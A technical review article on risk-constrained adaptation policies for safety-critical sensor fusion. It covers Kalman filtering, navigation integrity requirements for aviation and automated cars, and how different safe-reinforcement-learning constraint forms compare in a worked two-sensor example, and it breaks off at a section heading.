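# Risk-constrained adaptation policies in safety-critical sensor fusion

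## What sensor fusion estimates and what integrity demands of it

Sensor fusion combines readings from several imperfect sensors into one estimate, such as a vehicle's position. Different sensors fail in different ways, so a good combination can be better than the best single sensor. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Houts and colleagues, 2019) describes a Ford research car that combines lidar, radar, cameras, a satellite receiver and an inertial unit (accelerometers and gyroscopes), because no single technology is good enough in all weather, road and traffic conditions.

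Sensor quality varies during operation, so many fusion systems include an adaptation policy, a rule (written by hand or learned from data) that changes how the system combines its sensors based on what it currently observes. Where lives depend on the estimate, the system must be accurate on average and also keep the probability of a large error without a warning below a stated limit. A risk-constrained adaptation policy improves accuracy only as far as that limit allows. Navigation, especially in aviation, has the most exact definitions of this limit.

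### Weighting the sensors

Suppose a vehicle on a straight track has two position sensors. Sensor A's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and sensor B's have one of 1.0 m. If the errors are independent and average zero, the most accurate weighted average gives each sensor a weight proportional to one over its variance, which is 4 for A and 1 for B, or 80% and 20%. The fused estimate then has a standard deviation of 0.45 m, slightly better than A alone.

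Now suppose that sensor A has a probability of 10⁻⁴ of a fault that shifts its reading by 10 m, and that sensor B has no faults. With the weights above, a fault in A moves the fused estimate by 8 m. If the vehicle can tolerate an error of 5 m, and the probability of exceeding that without warning must be at most 10⁻⁷, the most accurate weights are not acceptable by themselves.

Vehicles move between readings, so the system must also carry its estimate forward in time. The standard tool is the Kalman filter. It stores an estimate x of quantities such as position and speed, and a covariance matrix P, which is the filter's computed uncertainty in x. One cycle runs as follows.

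1. Prediction: x⁻ = F x and P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q. The matrix F describes how the vehicle moves in one time step. The process covariance Q adds uncertainty for everything that this description leaves out.
2. Innovation: ν = z − H x⁻. Here z is the sensor's reading and H x⁻ is the reading that the filter predicted. The expected spread of ν is S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R, where the measurement covariance R is the filter's stated uncertainty about the sensor.
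3. Gain: K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹.
4. Update: x = x⁻ + K ν and P = (I − K H) P⁻, where I is the identity matrix.

In one dimension, with a sensor that measures position directly, the gain is P⁻ / (P⁻ + R). A predicted variance of 1 m² and a sensor variance of 0.25 m² give a gain of 0.8, the same weight sensor A received above, with the prediction in place of sensor B. A larger Q moves weight towards the sensor, and a larger R moves it towards the prediction.

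The formulas for P and K do not include the reading z, so in a linear filter with fixed Q and R, an engineer could compute every gain before the vehicle sets off. A sensor that develops a fault during the trip therefore keeps its full weight, and the filter's stated uncertainty stays as small as before.

### Why fixed covariances fail

The European system EGNOS monitors GPS from ground stations and broadcasts corrections and error bounds through geostationary satellites. The European Union's *EGNOS Safety of Life (SoL) for Aviation Service Definition Document* (2024) warns that signals reflected from buildings and vehicles can cause position errors of a few tens of metres, especially for slow or stationary users. EGNOS cannot correct these errors, because they are local to the receiver.

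Tunnels block satellite signals completely. *Beyond Dead Reckoning* (Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues, 2026), a position paper without experiments, describes how inertial sensors and wheel counters bridge the outage, though inertial estimates drift and wheels slip. At the tunnel exit, a satellite fix may return with little noise but a large bias, which makes the estimate jump. Cameras also perform poorly in some conditions, such as rain on the lens, glare and darkness.

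One option is to set R permanently for the worst case. If the filter always used a standard deviation of 10 m for sensor A, a 10 m fault in that sensor would shift the fused estimate by only about 0.1 m. But the estimate's standard deviation in fault-free operation would rise from 0.45 m to about 1.0 m, and sensor A would be nearly useless in the 9,999 cases out of 10,000 when it works.

An adaptation policy tries to avoid that price by raising R only when something looks wrong. It may use signal strength, image quality or recent innovations. For innovations the usual statistic is d² = νᵀ S⁻¹ ν, which compares the innovation with its expected spread. Saad Saoud and colleagues propose a rule of this kind for tunnel exits. The filter admits the returning satellite signal only after d² has stayed below a threshold for several readings in a row and other checks have passed, and the signal's weight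 can then grow gradually. A learned policy replaces such thresholds with a function fitted to data. (The measurement covariance is only one of the quantities that a policy may adjust.)

Adaptation introduces its own hazard, because a policy that lowers R for a biased sensor increases the error while reducing the stated uncertainty.

### The vocabulary of integrity

Integrity is the trust a user can place in an estimate, and it includes the system's ability to warn the user in time when they should not rely on that estimate. Most of the terms below follow the European Union's definitions for EGNOS.

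- The alert limit is the largest error that the operation can tolerate without a warning.
- The time to alert is the longest permissible delay between the start of an out-of-tolerance condition and the warning.
- Integrity risk is the probability, over a stated exposure such as one landing approach or one hour, that the error exceeds the alert limit and no warning arrives within the time to alert. The largest value that the requirement allows is the risk budget.
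- Continuity is the probability that service runs without interruption once an operation has begun.
- Availability is the share of time in which users may rely on the system.

The true error is unknown during operation, so the system cannot compare it with the alert limit. Instead, it computes a protection level, a bound that the error should exceed no more often than the risk budget allows. If the protection level is larger than the alert limit, the system withdraws its service for that operation.

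| | Protection level below alert limit | Protection level above alert limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error below alert limit | Safe, and in service | Safe but unavailable: the estimate was good enough and nobody could use it |
| Error above alert limit | Dangerous: the user relies on a bad estimate and gets no warning | Unavailable, and rightly so: the warning protects the user if it arrives in time |

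Navigation engineers plot the same cases in the Stanford diagram, with the true error on one axis and the protection level on the other. The two are equal along the diagonal. An error above the protection level but below the alert limit makes the information misleading but not yet hazardous, because the bound has failed and the error is within the vehicle's tolerance only by chance.

Sources differ on which of these events they count. In a study of future satellite navigation, the FAA, the United States aviation regulator, counted as hazardous any error that exceeds the protection level for longer than the time to alert. This is stricter than counting errors above the alert limit, because the protection level is below the alert limit while the system is in service, so an error can exceed the protection level without exceeding the alert limit.

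The design is hard because the protection level must be both valid and small enough to use. A protection level of a thousand kilometres would easily meet an integrity requirement, but the system would never be available.

### What the requirements are

The aviation example is LPV-200, a satellite-guided approach down to a decision height of 200 feet (61 m), where the pilot either lands or goes around. Annex 10 of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets the requirements for this kind of approach under Category I. As the European Union reproduces them, they allow an integrity risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ in any approach, with a horizontal alert limit of 40 m and a time to alert of 6 seconds. Continuity risk may be at most 8 × 10⁻⁶ in any 15 seconds, and availability must be at least 0.99. The vertical alert limit for LPV-200 is 35 m. The FAA's study split the integrity risk evenly and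 gave 10⁻⁷ to the vertical direction, which is harder to satisfy.

A single alert limit proved too coarse, because a vertical error well below 35 m can still bring the aircraft to its decision height too near the runway. The crew may then try to land at an unusually high rate of descent. ICAO's rules therefore add two limits for approaches with a vertical alert limit above 10 m. Without faults, the probability of a vertical error above 10 m must stay below 10⁻⁷ per 150 seconds. With a system failure, the probability of a vertical error above 15 m must stay below 10⁻⁵.

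These figures also do not cover the whole aircraft. The Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines' *Amendment to Philippine Civil Aviation Regulations* (2020), which adopts ICAO's table into national rules, applies them to the signals in combination with a failure-free receiver, so receiver faults need a separate budget.

EGNOS suggests that continuity is relaxed before integrity. For LPV-200, it commits to the same integrity figure as ICAO, but even in the core of the service area it commits only to a continuity risk below 10⁻⁴ per 15 seconds, more than ten times the risk ICAO specifies. ICAO's guidance lets authorities publish approaches in areas that miss the continuity requirement if they take operational measures against interruptions.

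Roads have no equivalent of Annex 10. Reid and colleagues at Ford derived a localisation requirement from a safety target and the geometry of American roads. Their target was to make driving a hundred times safer, about as safe per mile as commercial aviation, which they put at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per vehicle mile. They assumed one fatal crash for every hundred failures. They allocated half of the resulting allowed failure rate to the vehicle's own systems and half to the automated driver, and a tenth of the driver's half to localisation. That gives localisation 10⁻⁹ failures per mile, or between 10⁻⁸ and 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour at speeds of 10 to 85 miles per hour. They adopted the stricter limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

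The alert limits follow from the width of the lane. A 2.1 m car in a 3.6 m freeway lane has 0.75 m on each side. Curvature reduces this to 0.72 m, and allowing 0.15 m for heading errors leaves a lateral limit of 0.57 m. On local streets the limit is 0.29 m. These are one company's design figures. The geometry is much more certain than the risk number, which depends on a ratio of crashes to failures estimated only to within an order of magnitude.

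The demands are looser when a human driver supervises. *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) gives a position error of 1.11 m at 4.89 standard deviations, a tail probability of about 10⁻⁶. This is in the range of ASIL B, one of the middle levels of the automotive safety standard ISO 26262.

| Operation | Alert limit | Integrity risk allowed | Accuracy (95%) | Source |
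| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LPV-200, vertical | 35 m | 10⁻⁷ per approach | 4 m | FAA |
| Automated car, freeway, lateral | 0.57 m | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 0.20 m | Reid and colleagues |
| Automated car, local street, lateral | 0.29 m | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 0.10 m | Reid and colleagues |
| Driver assistance, Level 2+ | 1.11 m | about 10⁻⁶ per hour | 0.44 m | *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* |

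An approach takes about 150 seconds, so a risk of 10⁻⁷ per approach equals 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour of flying approaches. The freeway figure is 240 times lower per hour, and its alert limit is some sixty times tighter. But an aircraft needs the approach service for a few minutes per flight, while an automated car needs its position for the whole journey.

### Why average accuracy says little

Reid and colleagues calculated the accuracy column for cars by dividing the alert limits by 2.92, so it contains no independent information. This figure is the ratio between 5.73 standard deviations, which a Gaussian error exceeds with probability 10⁻⁸, and 1.96, which it exceeds with probability 5%. They note that real localisation errors may not be Gaussian, and the ratio depends strongly on the error distribution. If the errors follow a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common model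 for data with frequent outliers, the ratio is about 190. A car with the same 95% accuracy of 0.20 m would then need a bound of 38 m.

Rare faults are just as harmful but harder to notice. In the two-sensor example, the fused estimate has a 95% error of 0.88 m. Adding sensor A's faults changes that figure by less than a millimetre, but raises the probability of an error above 5 m from practically zero to 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the risk budget. A test of 10,000 independent readings would include one fault on average, and might well include none.

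The example is realistic. The FAA's study puts the historical rate of GPS signal faults at about three a year for the whole constellation, or 10⁻⁵ per satellite per hour. For a receiver that uses ten satellites, the chance that a fault begins during a 150-second approach is then about 4 × 10⁻⁶, twenty times ICAO's full allowance. Not every fault would cause a hazardous position error, but because this probability exceeds the allowance, the systems need monitors that detect faults and exclude the affected satellites. Saad Saoud and colleagues make a similar point about learned noise models, whose mean error may be acceptable even when the tail risk exceeds the declared bound. They prefer a larger error with a correct bound to a smaller one with occasional undetected jumps into the wrong lane.

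Training an adaptation policy only to reduce average error does almost nothing to make it avoid such events. The means of correcting this are scattered across three literatures that seldom cite one another. Research on navigation integrity provides fault models and protection levels, but mostly for fusion rules that engineers fixed in advance. Safe reinforcement learning trains policies to maximise a reward while keeping a separate cost, commonly averaged over many runs, under a limit. Statistical risk control uses held-out data to set a threshold so that the expected loss on new cases of the same kind stays below a chosen level. In navigation integrity, "risk" means the probability of one specific event in one approach or one hour, calculated with assumed probabilities for faults that the test data may never contain. A low average cost or loss does not by itself bound that probability at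 10⁻⁷.

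## Writing the integrity requirement as a constraint

Each time it acts, an adaptation policy π makes two decisions: how to combine the sensors, and whether to warn the user. Let ε be the error of the resulting estimate and ℓ the alert limit. The design problem is then:

minimise E[ε²] over all policies π, subject to R(π) ≤ R_max and C(π) ≤ C_max.

Here E[ε²] is the mean squared error while the system is in service, R(π) is the integrity risk, and R_max is the risk budget. C(π) is the probability of a service interruption, and C_max is the largest value the continuity requirement allows. If accuracy is already good enough, a designer may instead maximise availability under the same two constraints.

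Neither constraint is enough alone: a policy that always warns has no integrity risk, and one that never warns causes no interruptions.

Yan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* that nobody can observe integrity risk directly. Engineers calculate it from assumptions about normal errors, the dependence between error sources, and the possible faults and their probabilities. The constraint therefore limits a calculated risk, which may be inaccurate if an assumption is wrong, even if the arithmetic is right.

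### Dividing the budget

The calculation starts with a list of fault hypotheses. H₀ is operation without faults, and each of H₁ to H_h is a fault in a particular sensor or group of sensors. Joerger and Pervan (2016), in *Fault Detection and Exclusion Using Solution Separation and Chi-Squared ARAIM*, use such a list for receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), in which a satellite receiver compares redundant signals to find a faulty one. Their integrity requirement is:

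Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) × P(|ε| > ℓ and q < T | Hᵢ) ≤ R_max − P_NM.

The statistic q measures how much the signals disagree, and the receiver raises an alert when q reaches the threshold T. Each term in the sum is the prior probability of a hypothesis times the probability of a large, undetected error under that hypothesis. P_NM is the total probability of fault combinations so rare that the receiver does not monitor them. Joerger and Pervan subtract all of it from the budget, as if every one of those faults caused a hazardous error.

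With a budget of 10⁻⁷, a fault with a prior probability of 10⁻⁴ can be allowed to cause a large, undetected error in at most one in a thousand of the cases where it occurs, and only if no other hypothesis uses any of the budget. The fault-free hypothesis has a prior probability of almost 1, so errors from ordinary noise must stay within the alert limit in all but one case in ten million.

The size of a fault is usually unknown, so the method takes the size that makes each term largest. With a monitor, this is typically a moderate size, because small faults do little harm and large ones are easy to detect.

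A designer can check only the sum of the risks across hypotheses, or can fix each hypothesis's share in advance. *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users*, by Pullen, Walter and Enge, shows a fault tree (a diagram that traces a failure back to its possible causes) for a ground-based landing aid. The tree divides a total risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach among the causes. Fixed shares let engineers check each cause separately, but any share that a cause does not need is wasted. Pullen and colleagues also warn against multiplying the probabilities of individual failures to get the probability of several at once. Satellites and ground receivers are often nearly identical, so a failure in one may indicate a weakness that the others share.

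The budget must also cover the whole operation. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe the standard bound that the probability of at least one unsafe step is no greater than the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps. For a 150-second approach with one estimate per second, splitting 10⁻⁷ equally gives each estimate 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is safe but can be much stricter than necessary. If the error hardly changed during the approach, the risk for the whole approach would be about the same as for a single estimate, and the sum would overstate it by a factor of about 150. The true risk lies between the two figures, depending on how quickly the errors change. In *Baseline Advanced RAIM User Algorithm*, Blanch, Walter and colleagues propose adding the effect of exposure over time to the standard algorithm for Advanced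 RAIM, a version of RAIM that uses several satellite constellations.

Continuity has a similar sum:

C = P(alert | H₀) P(H₀) + Σᵢ P(alert | Hᵢ) P(Hᵢ) + P_other ≤ C_max,

where the sum now runs over the faults only. The first term covers false alerts and the second covers correct ones. P_other covers other interruptions, such as unscheduled satellite outages. A lower threshold T catches more faults but causes more false alerts, so the continuity budget limits how sensitive the monitor can be.

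Correct alerts can also use up the continuity budget. A good detector catches nearly every fault, so the second term is about equal to the total fault probability. If that probability is 10⁻⁴ and the continuity budget for the same exposure is 8 × 10⁻⁶, the system uses about twelve times its budget even with no false alerts. To meet the budget, it has to exclude the faulty sensor and continue with the others. Joerger and Pervan's integrity equation includes the risk that the receiver excludes the wrong signal.

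### The two-sensor example

Let w be the weight on sensor A and 1 − w the weight on sensor B. The fused estimate has a variance of σ² = 0.25w² + (1 − w)², and a fault in A shifts it by 10w metres. Suppose there is no monitor and the system produces a single estimate, so that neither alerts nor exposure over time matter. The integrity risk is then:

R(w) = 0.9999 × P(|ε| > 5 | no fault) + 0.0001 × P(|ε| > 5 | fault in A).

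The error is Gaussian in both cases, and its mean is zero without the fault and 10w with it. The protection level in the table is the value that the absolute error exceeds with probability exactly 10⁻⁷.

| Weight on A | Standard deviation | Risk without a fault | Risk from the fault | Total risk | Protection level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.000 m | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | negligible | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.33 m |
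| 0.165 | 0.839 m | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.52 m |
| 0.27 | 0.742 m | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.99 m |
| 0.5 | 0.559 m | negligible | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.73 m |
| 0.8 | 0.447 m | negligible | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 9.38 m |

The most accurate weight, 0.8, still exceeds the budget a thousand times over. Ignoring sensor A doesn't work either, because sensor B's noise alone exceeds 5 m with probability 5.7 × 10⁻⁷, almost six times the budget. Giving A a little weight averages out some of that noise.

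The budget allows weights from about 0.06 to 0.27. Risk is lowest near 0.165, but the objective is to minimize error within the budget, which gives a weight of 0.27. The standard deviation at this weight is about two thirds higher than at the most accurate weight.

A fixed split of the budget would make the estimate slightly less accurate. If each hypothesis were given half, the fault hypothesis would be limited to 5 × 10⁻⁸, and the largest permitted weight would fall to 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.76 m. At that weight, the fault-free hypothesis would use less than a thousandth of its half.

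These results assume that the fault is known to be 10 m. For a fault of 20 m, the best permitted weight is only about 0.11. Above about 25 m, no weight satisfies the budget, because any weight large enough to reduce the noise sufficiently also lets through too much of the fault. If the fault can be any size, every positive weight fails. Even a weight of 0.01 turns a 1,000 m fault into a 10 m error, so the risk is again close to 10⁻⁴. A weight of zero fails because of noise, so the problem has no solution without a monitor. A monitor that compares the two sensors would catch the largest faults and limit the size of those that remain undetected.

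Navigation researchers have long proposed trading accuracy for integrity in this way. Ober (2000), in *Designing Integrity into Position Estimation*, pointed out that positioning algorithms generally optimise accuracy and that, even with fault detection added, they provide less integrity than the same measurements allow. He proposed optimising integrity directly.

Joerger, Langel and Pervan (2016), in *Integrity Risk Minimisation in RAIM Part 2*, calculated this trade-off for satellite navigation. For one arrangement of six satellites, with a 15 m alert limit and a fault probability of 10⁻⁴ per satellite, a full search over all the weights reduced the integrity risk from 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ but raised the standard deviation of the vertical position from 1.49 m to 2.02 m. Their simpler method finds the satellite whose removal is likely to move the position most, then moves the estimate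 part of the way towards the position computed without it. Reducing w from 0.8 likewise moves the estimate towards the one computed without sensor A. The simpler method reduced the integrity risk to 5.1 × 10⁻⁸, which is also within the budget of 10⁻⁷.

These figures cover single faults only. If faults are independent, the fifteen possible pairs have a total probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, which exceeds the whole budget, so the six-satellite case is an illustration, not a complete safety calculation. The paper's worldwide simulation used a lower fault probability of 10⁻⁵ and a 10 m alert limit. In that simulation, a fast version of the simpler method raised average availability from 92.6% to 96.7%. The standard deviation rose by less than 4% on average, so the loss of accuracy is usually much smaller than in the six-satellite case.

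### What other forms of constraint permit

Safe reinforcement learning mostly uses a different constraint. Its usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each step t, the policy earns a reward and incurs a separate cost cₜ, and the expected total cost must stay under a limit ξ:

E[Σₜ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ ξ.

The discount factor γ is at most 1 and reduces the influence of later steps. The choice of cost determines what the constraint permits. If the cost is the size of the error, many small errors can offset a rare large one. In the two-sensor example, the mean absolute error at a weight of 0.8 is only 0.36 m, so that weight would satisfy a 5 m limit on the mean.

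The cost can instead be 1 at every step with a large, unannounced error and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected total cost is the expected number of hazardous steps, which is never less than the probability of at least one. A limit of 10⁻⁷ on this expected total therefore guarantees an integrity risk of at most 10⁻⁷. The limit is stricter than necessary when hazards last several steps, because every hazardous step adds to the total. Discounting removes the guarantee because later steps count for less. With γ = 0.99, a hazardous step 150 steps into an approach adds only 0.22.

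A chance constraint limits the probability itself: P(at least one hazardous step) ≤ δ. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) note that a suitable cost can make the expected-cost constraint imply the chance constraint, but that the two are not equivalent. The chance constraint matches the integrity requirement most closely. Wachi and colleagues explain that most earlier work avoids it because it is hard to solve directly, so researchers approximate it, often with the sum over steps. The chance constraint also treats all violations alike. Pullen and colleagues criticise integrity requirements for this, since an error just above the alert limit counts the same as one ten times as large.

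Chance constraints can vary widely in strictness. *A Particle Filtering Framework for Integrity Risk of GNSS-Camera Sensor Fusion* (2021) requires the position to lie within the alert limit with a probability of at least 90%. This has the same form as aviation's requirement but permits a million times the risk of a 10⁻⁷ budget.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes the size of rare losses into account. For a loss L, it is the mean of the worst fraction β of cases:

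CVaR_β(L) = (1/β) ∫ F⁻¹(u) du, with u running from 1 − β to 1.

F⁻¹(u) is the loss that a fraction u of cases do not exceed. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) recommends constraining CVaR where severe events are rare, because this keeps the mean loss in the worst cases below a tolerable level. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses CVaR as an objective for automated driving at intersections without traffic lights. Its policy chooses the action whose worst outcomes have the best average. A separate component corrects unsafe actions, because the learned policy has no formal safety guarantee.

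Whether CVaR is useful for integrity depends on β. With β = 5% in the two-sensor example, a weight of 0.8 gives a mean error of 1.06 m over the worst 5% of cases. This is well within a 5 m limit, because faults make up only one in five hundred of those cases. With β = 10⁻⁷, the same limit is stricter than the chance constraint. If the mean error over the worst 10⁻⁷ of cases is at most 5 m, errors above 5 m can occur in at most 10⁻⁷ of all cases. At a weight of 0.27 this mean is 5.20 m, so the weight must fall to 0.24 to meet the limit.

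A worst-case constraint has to hold for every member of a stated set, such as all faults up to 20 m. If the members are probability distributions, researchers call the set an ambiguity set. The constraint offers no protection against anything outside the set, such as a 30 m fault in this example. Wachi and colleagues also list constraints that must hold with probability 1. With Gaussian noise, a fusion system can meet such a constraint only by never providing an estimate, because a Gaussian error can exceed any limit.

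| Constraint | Best permitted weight on A | Standard deviation | Risk with a 10 m fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean absolute error at most 5 m | 0.80 | 0.447 m | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Error above 5 m with probability at most 10% | 0.80 | 0.447 m | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Mean of the worst 5% at most 5 m | 0.80 | 0.447 m | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Error above 5 m with probability at most 10⁻⁷ | 0.27 | 0.742 m | 9.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
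| Mean of the worst 10⁻⁷ at most 5 m | 0.24 | 0.77 m | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Error above 5 m with probability at most 10⁻⁷, for any fault up to 20 m | 0.11 | 0.89 m | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Error never above 5 m | none | – | – |

During operation, navigation systems normally check a surrogate: the protection level must be no greater than the alert limit. Joerger and colleagues find the protection level p by solving:

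P(H₀) P(|ε| > p | H₀) + Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(|εᵢ| + Tᵢ > p | Hᵢ) = R_max − P_NM,

where the sum runs over the fault hypotheses. Here εᵢ is the error of the estimate that leaves out the suspect satellite, and Tᵢ is the largest difference between this estimate and the one in use that does not trigger an alert. The size of the fault does not appear, so the receiver need not know it.

This formula is conservative because it sets the probability of missing each fault to 1, so it may reject an estimate that meets the actual requirement. When Joerger and colleagues calculated the integrity risk directly, average availability rose from 96.7% to 98.1%. The direct calculation took nearly 2,000 times as long as conventional RAIM, while the fast method took only about twice as long.

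The surrogate is more dangerous when the policy can influence the protection level. In the two-sensor example, omitting the fault hypothesis at a weight of 0.8 gives a protection level of 2.38 m instead of the correct 9.38 m. Lowering the measurement covariance of a biased sensor similarly makes the requirement appear to hold even though the actual risk has grown.

### Average and specific risk

All these probabilities depend on which cases they cover. Suppose the integrity risk is 10⁻⁹ for 99% of the time and 9 × 10⁻⁶ for the remaining 1%, when conditions are bad. The average is 0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 9 × 10⁻⁶, or 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, which is within a budget of 10⁻⁷. But users in the bad conditions face 90 times the permitted risk. If those conditions occur mostly at one airport or in one kind of street, the same people may face that higher risk every day.

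Optimisation under a constraint on average risk tends to distribute risk unevenly across conditions. It allocates more risk where each added unit improves accuracy the most, which may well be in a few difficult conditions.

Aviation does not normally accept this averaging. *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel* (Walter, Enge and DeCleene, 2012) describes how experts interpreted the 10⁻⁷ requirement for WAAS, the American counterpart of EGNOS. The panel applied it to each approach, at the worst time and place for which the system is declared available, so a safety margin at one airport or time cannot make up for a shortfall at another. The panel defined the risk of an approach as the fraction of users who would have an error above the protection level, among a very large number of imagined users in essentially the same conditions.

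Some averaging is still unavoidable. Walter and colleagues permit it for conditions that are both rare and random. Rarity keeps a user from meeting the dangerous condition repeatedly, and randomness rules out predictable violations. If a condition correlates with something the system can observe, or with how people use it, the designer should not average over that condition.

The two-sensor example needs this exception. If sensor A has a fault, the integrity risk at a weight of 0.27 is about 10⁻³, ten thousand times the budget. The weight is acceptable only because the calculation averages over whether a fault occurs, which is reasonable for a rare fault that nobody can foresee.

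Pullen and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the WAAS paper, argue that most users outside aviation should use average risk, which they define as the probability of unsafe conditions with every unknown weighted by its estimated probability. Specific risk instead assumes that each credible event someone could have known about occurs in its most harmful form. Their main objections are that specific risk mixes the probability of harm with aviation's particular aversion to risk, so its results don't transfer well to other users, and that it directs effort towards a few peculiar scenarios. Their example is a 40 m error in a ground-based landing system during an extreme ionospheric disturbance. They say its probability is almost certainly below 10⁻¹⁰ per approach, but the measures against it considerably reduce availability.

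Pullen and colleagues support the argument with WAAS records from 2004 to 2010. At the moments of the largest vertical errors in each quarter, the protection level was on average 5.4 times the error. They estimate that the records contain between 28 million and 140 million independent samples. Errors should exceed an exact 10⁻⁷ bound about 3 to 14 times in that many samples, so the WAAS bounds are very conservative on average. For average-risk users, they suggest that horizontal protection levels of 15–20 m could shrink to 6–8 m, though they call this estimate preliminary.

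The records provide much less evidence about specific risk, because seven years may include few of the extreme conditions that the larger bounds guard against. The sample estimate also accounts for correlation over time but not between stations, which can share the same satellite and atmospheric errors.

For an adaptation policy, the argument for specific risk is stronger than for a fixed fusion rule. Such a policy exists because conditions are observable and the system can respond to them. If it uses signal strength or image quality to set the weights, then poor signal strength is no longer an unknown that the designer can average away. The constraint should then hold for each observable condition o in which the system offers its service:

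P(large, unannounced error | o) ≤ R_max.

In the 99% and 1% example, the policy would have to reduce the risk in the bad conditions to one ninetieth of its current level or withdraw the service there. A less demanding application can use average risk, but its designers should say so, because the two interpretations of the same figure may permit very different policies.

### Why a fixed penalty is not a constraint

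A designer can also put a price on risk and add it to the objective. In the two-sensor example, this means choosing w to minimise:

J(w) = σ² + λR(w),

where σ² is the fault-free variance and λ is the charge, in square metres, for one hazardous error. A charge of 1,000 m² looks severe next to a variance of 0.2 m². But the fault has a probability of only 10⁻⁴, so the expected charge at a weight of 0.8 is 0.1 m². Moving to 0.27 would raise the variance by 0.35 m². The minimum of J therefore stays at 0.8, a thousand times over the budget.

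Setting λ to about 400,000 m² gives a weight of 0.27. A value ten times larger lowers the weight to about 0.21 and uses only about an eighth of the budget, which sacrifices accuracy needlessly. The right value depends on the fault probability, the noise and the alert limit, so a designer rarely knows it in advance. Many methods therefore adjust λ during training, raising it when the risk is over the limit and lowering it when the risk is under. Wachi and colleagues explain why this suits expected-cost constraints. The value of a policy under the combined reward is its reward value plus λ times its cost value, so ordinary reinforcement learning can handle both at once.

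A matching λ does not always exist. As λ rises in the example, the best weight stays at 0.8 until λ reaches about 1,900 m², then jumps to about 0.45, where the risk is 2 × 10⁻⁵. No value of λ produces a weight between these two, so if the budget were 5 × 10⁻⁵, no λ would give the constrained solution, which is a weight of 0.5. A matching λ exists when the error and the risk are both convex functions of the setting (a straight line between two points on the curve never passes below it) and at least one setting has a risk strictly below the budget. At the actual budget of 10⁻⁷, a matching λ exists even though the risk is not convex over the whole range of weights.

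In a CMDP, policies may also choose at random between settings, which closes such gaps for constraints on expected cost but brings back the problem of averaging. A policy that used a weight of 0.8 on just under one approach in a thousand, and 0.165 on all others, would have an average risk of 10⁻⁷. On the approaches with the larger weight, which the system could identify, the risk would be 10⁻⁴.

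Another option is to penalise only the risk above the budget, by minimising σ² + κ max(0, R − R_max). Any κ above about 400,000 m² then gives a weight of 0.27. Mestres and colleagues use a function of this kind to prove that their training method converges. Their proof requires κ to exceed a bound that depends on how steeply the objective and the constraint change with the policy's parameters.

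## Choosing what the policy may change and building bounds into the fusion rule

A penalty shapes a policy only during training, so a trained network can still produce a bad output when its input differs from the training data. The harm depends on which quantity the network controls. If the designer lets the policy change only a quantity with known limits, some guarantees hold for every output, even bad ones.

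### What a bad output can do

| Quantity the policy sets | What a bad output can do | Limit the designer can impose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor weights | Give almost all the weight to a faulty sensor | Non-negative weights that sum to one, with a cap for each sensor |
| Measurement covariance | Too small: overweight the sensor and understate the error. Too large: waste a good sensor and weaken the fault test | A floor |
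| Process covariance | Too small: leave the estimate behind when the vehicle moves unexpectedly. Too large: make the estimate follow every reading, including faulty ones | A fixed range |
| Acceptance threshold | Too high: admit faulty readings. Too low: reject sound ones and interrupt service | A range that meets the integrity and continuity budgets |
| Sensor exclusion | Remove a sound sensor, or leave too few sensors to reveal a fault | A minimum set of remaining sensors |
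| The estimate itself | Report any position at all | A maximum distance from a conventional estimate |

A bad process covariance Q affects the filter beyond the step in which the policy sets it, because the filter carries the effect forward in P. In the one-dimensional filter with a predicted variance of 1 m² and a sensor variance of 0.25 m², the gain falls from 0.8 to 0.01 after 100 readings if the policy sets Q to zero. If the vehicle then moves 3 m in a way that the motion model missed, the next reading corrects only 3 cm of the error. If the filter also rejects readings more than five standard deviations from its prediction, it discards that reading, because the innovation is six times its expected standard deviation, and it may go on discarding correct readings indefinitely.

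Thresholds are just as sensitive. In the two-sensor example, the difference between the sensors' readings has a standard deviation of 1.12 m without a fault, and a 10 m fault in sensor A shifts it by 8.9 standard deviations. A monitor with a threshold of five standard deviations misses about 4 in 100,000 of these faults. If the policy raises the threshold to ten, the monitor misses about 85% of them.

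Excluding a sensor can also break the requirement, even though it seems cautious. Without sensor A, sensor B's noise alone exceeds the budget, as shown earlier. If the policy removes B by mistake, the system has nothing to compare A with.

A policy is hardest to bound when it controls the estimate directly. In *Deep Sensor Fusion with Constraint Safety Bounds for High Precision Localization*, Schmidt, Stumpp and colleagues classify methods as unsafe if they predict the position directly, because their output has no guaranteed relation to the current readings. They raise the same concern about KalmanNet, in which a network outputs the Kalman gain. A gain of 3, for example, would move the estimate by three times the difference between the sensor reading and the prediction.

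### The double role of covariance

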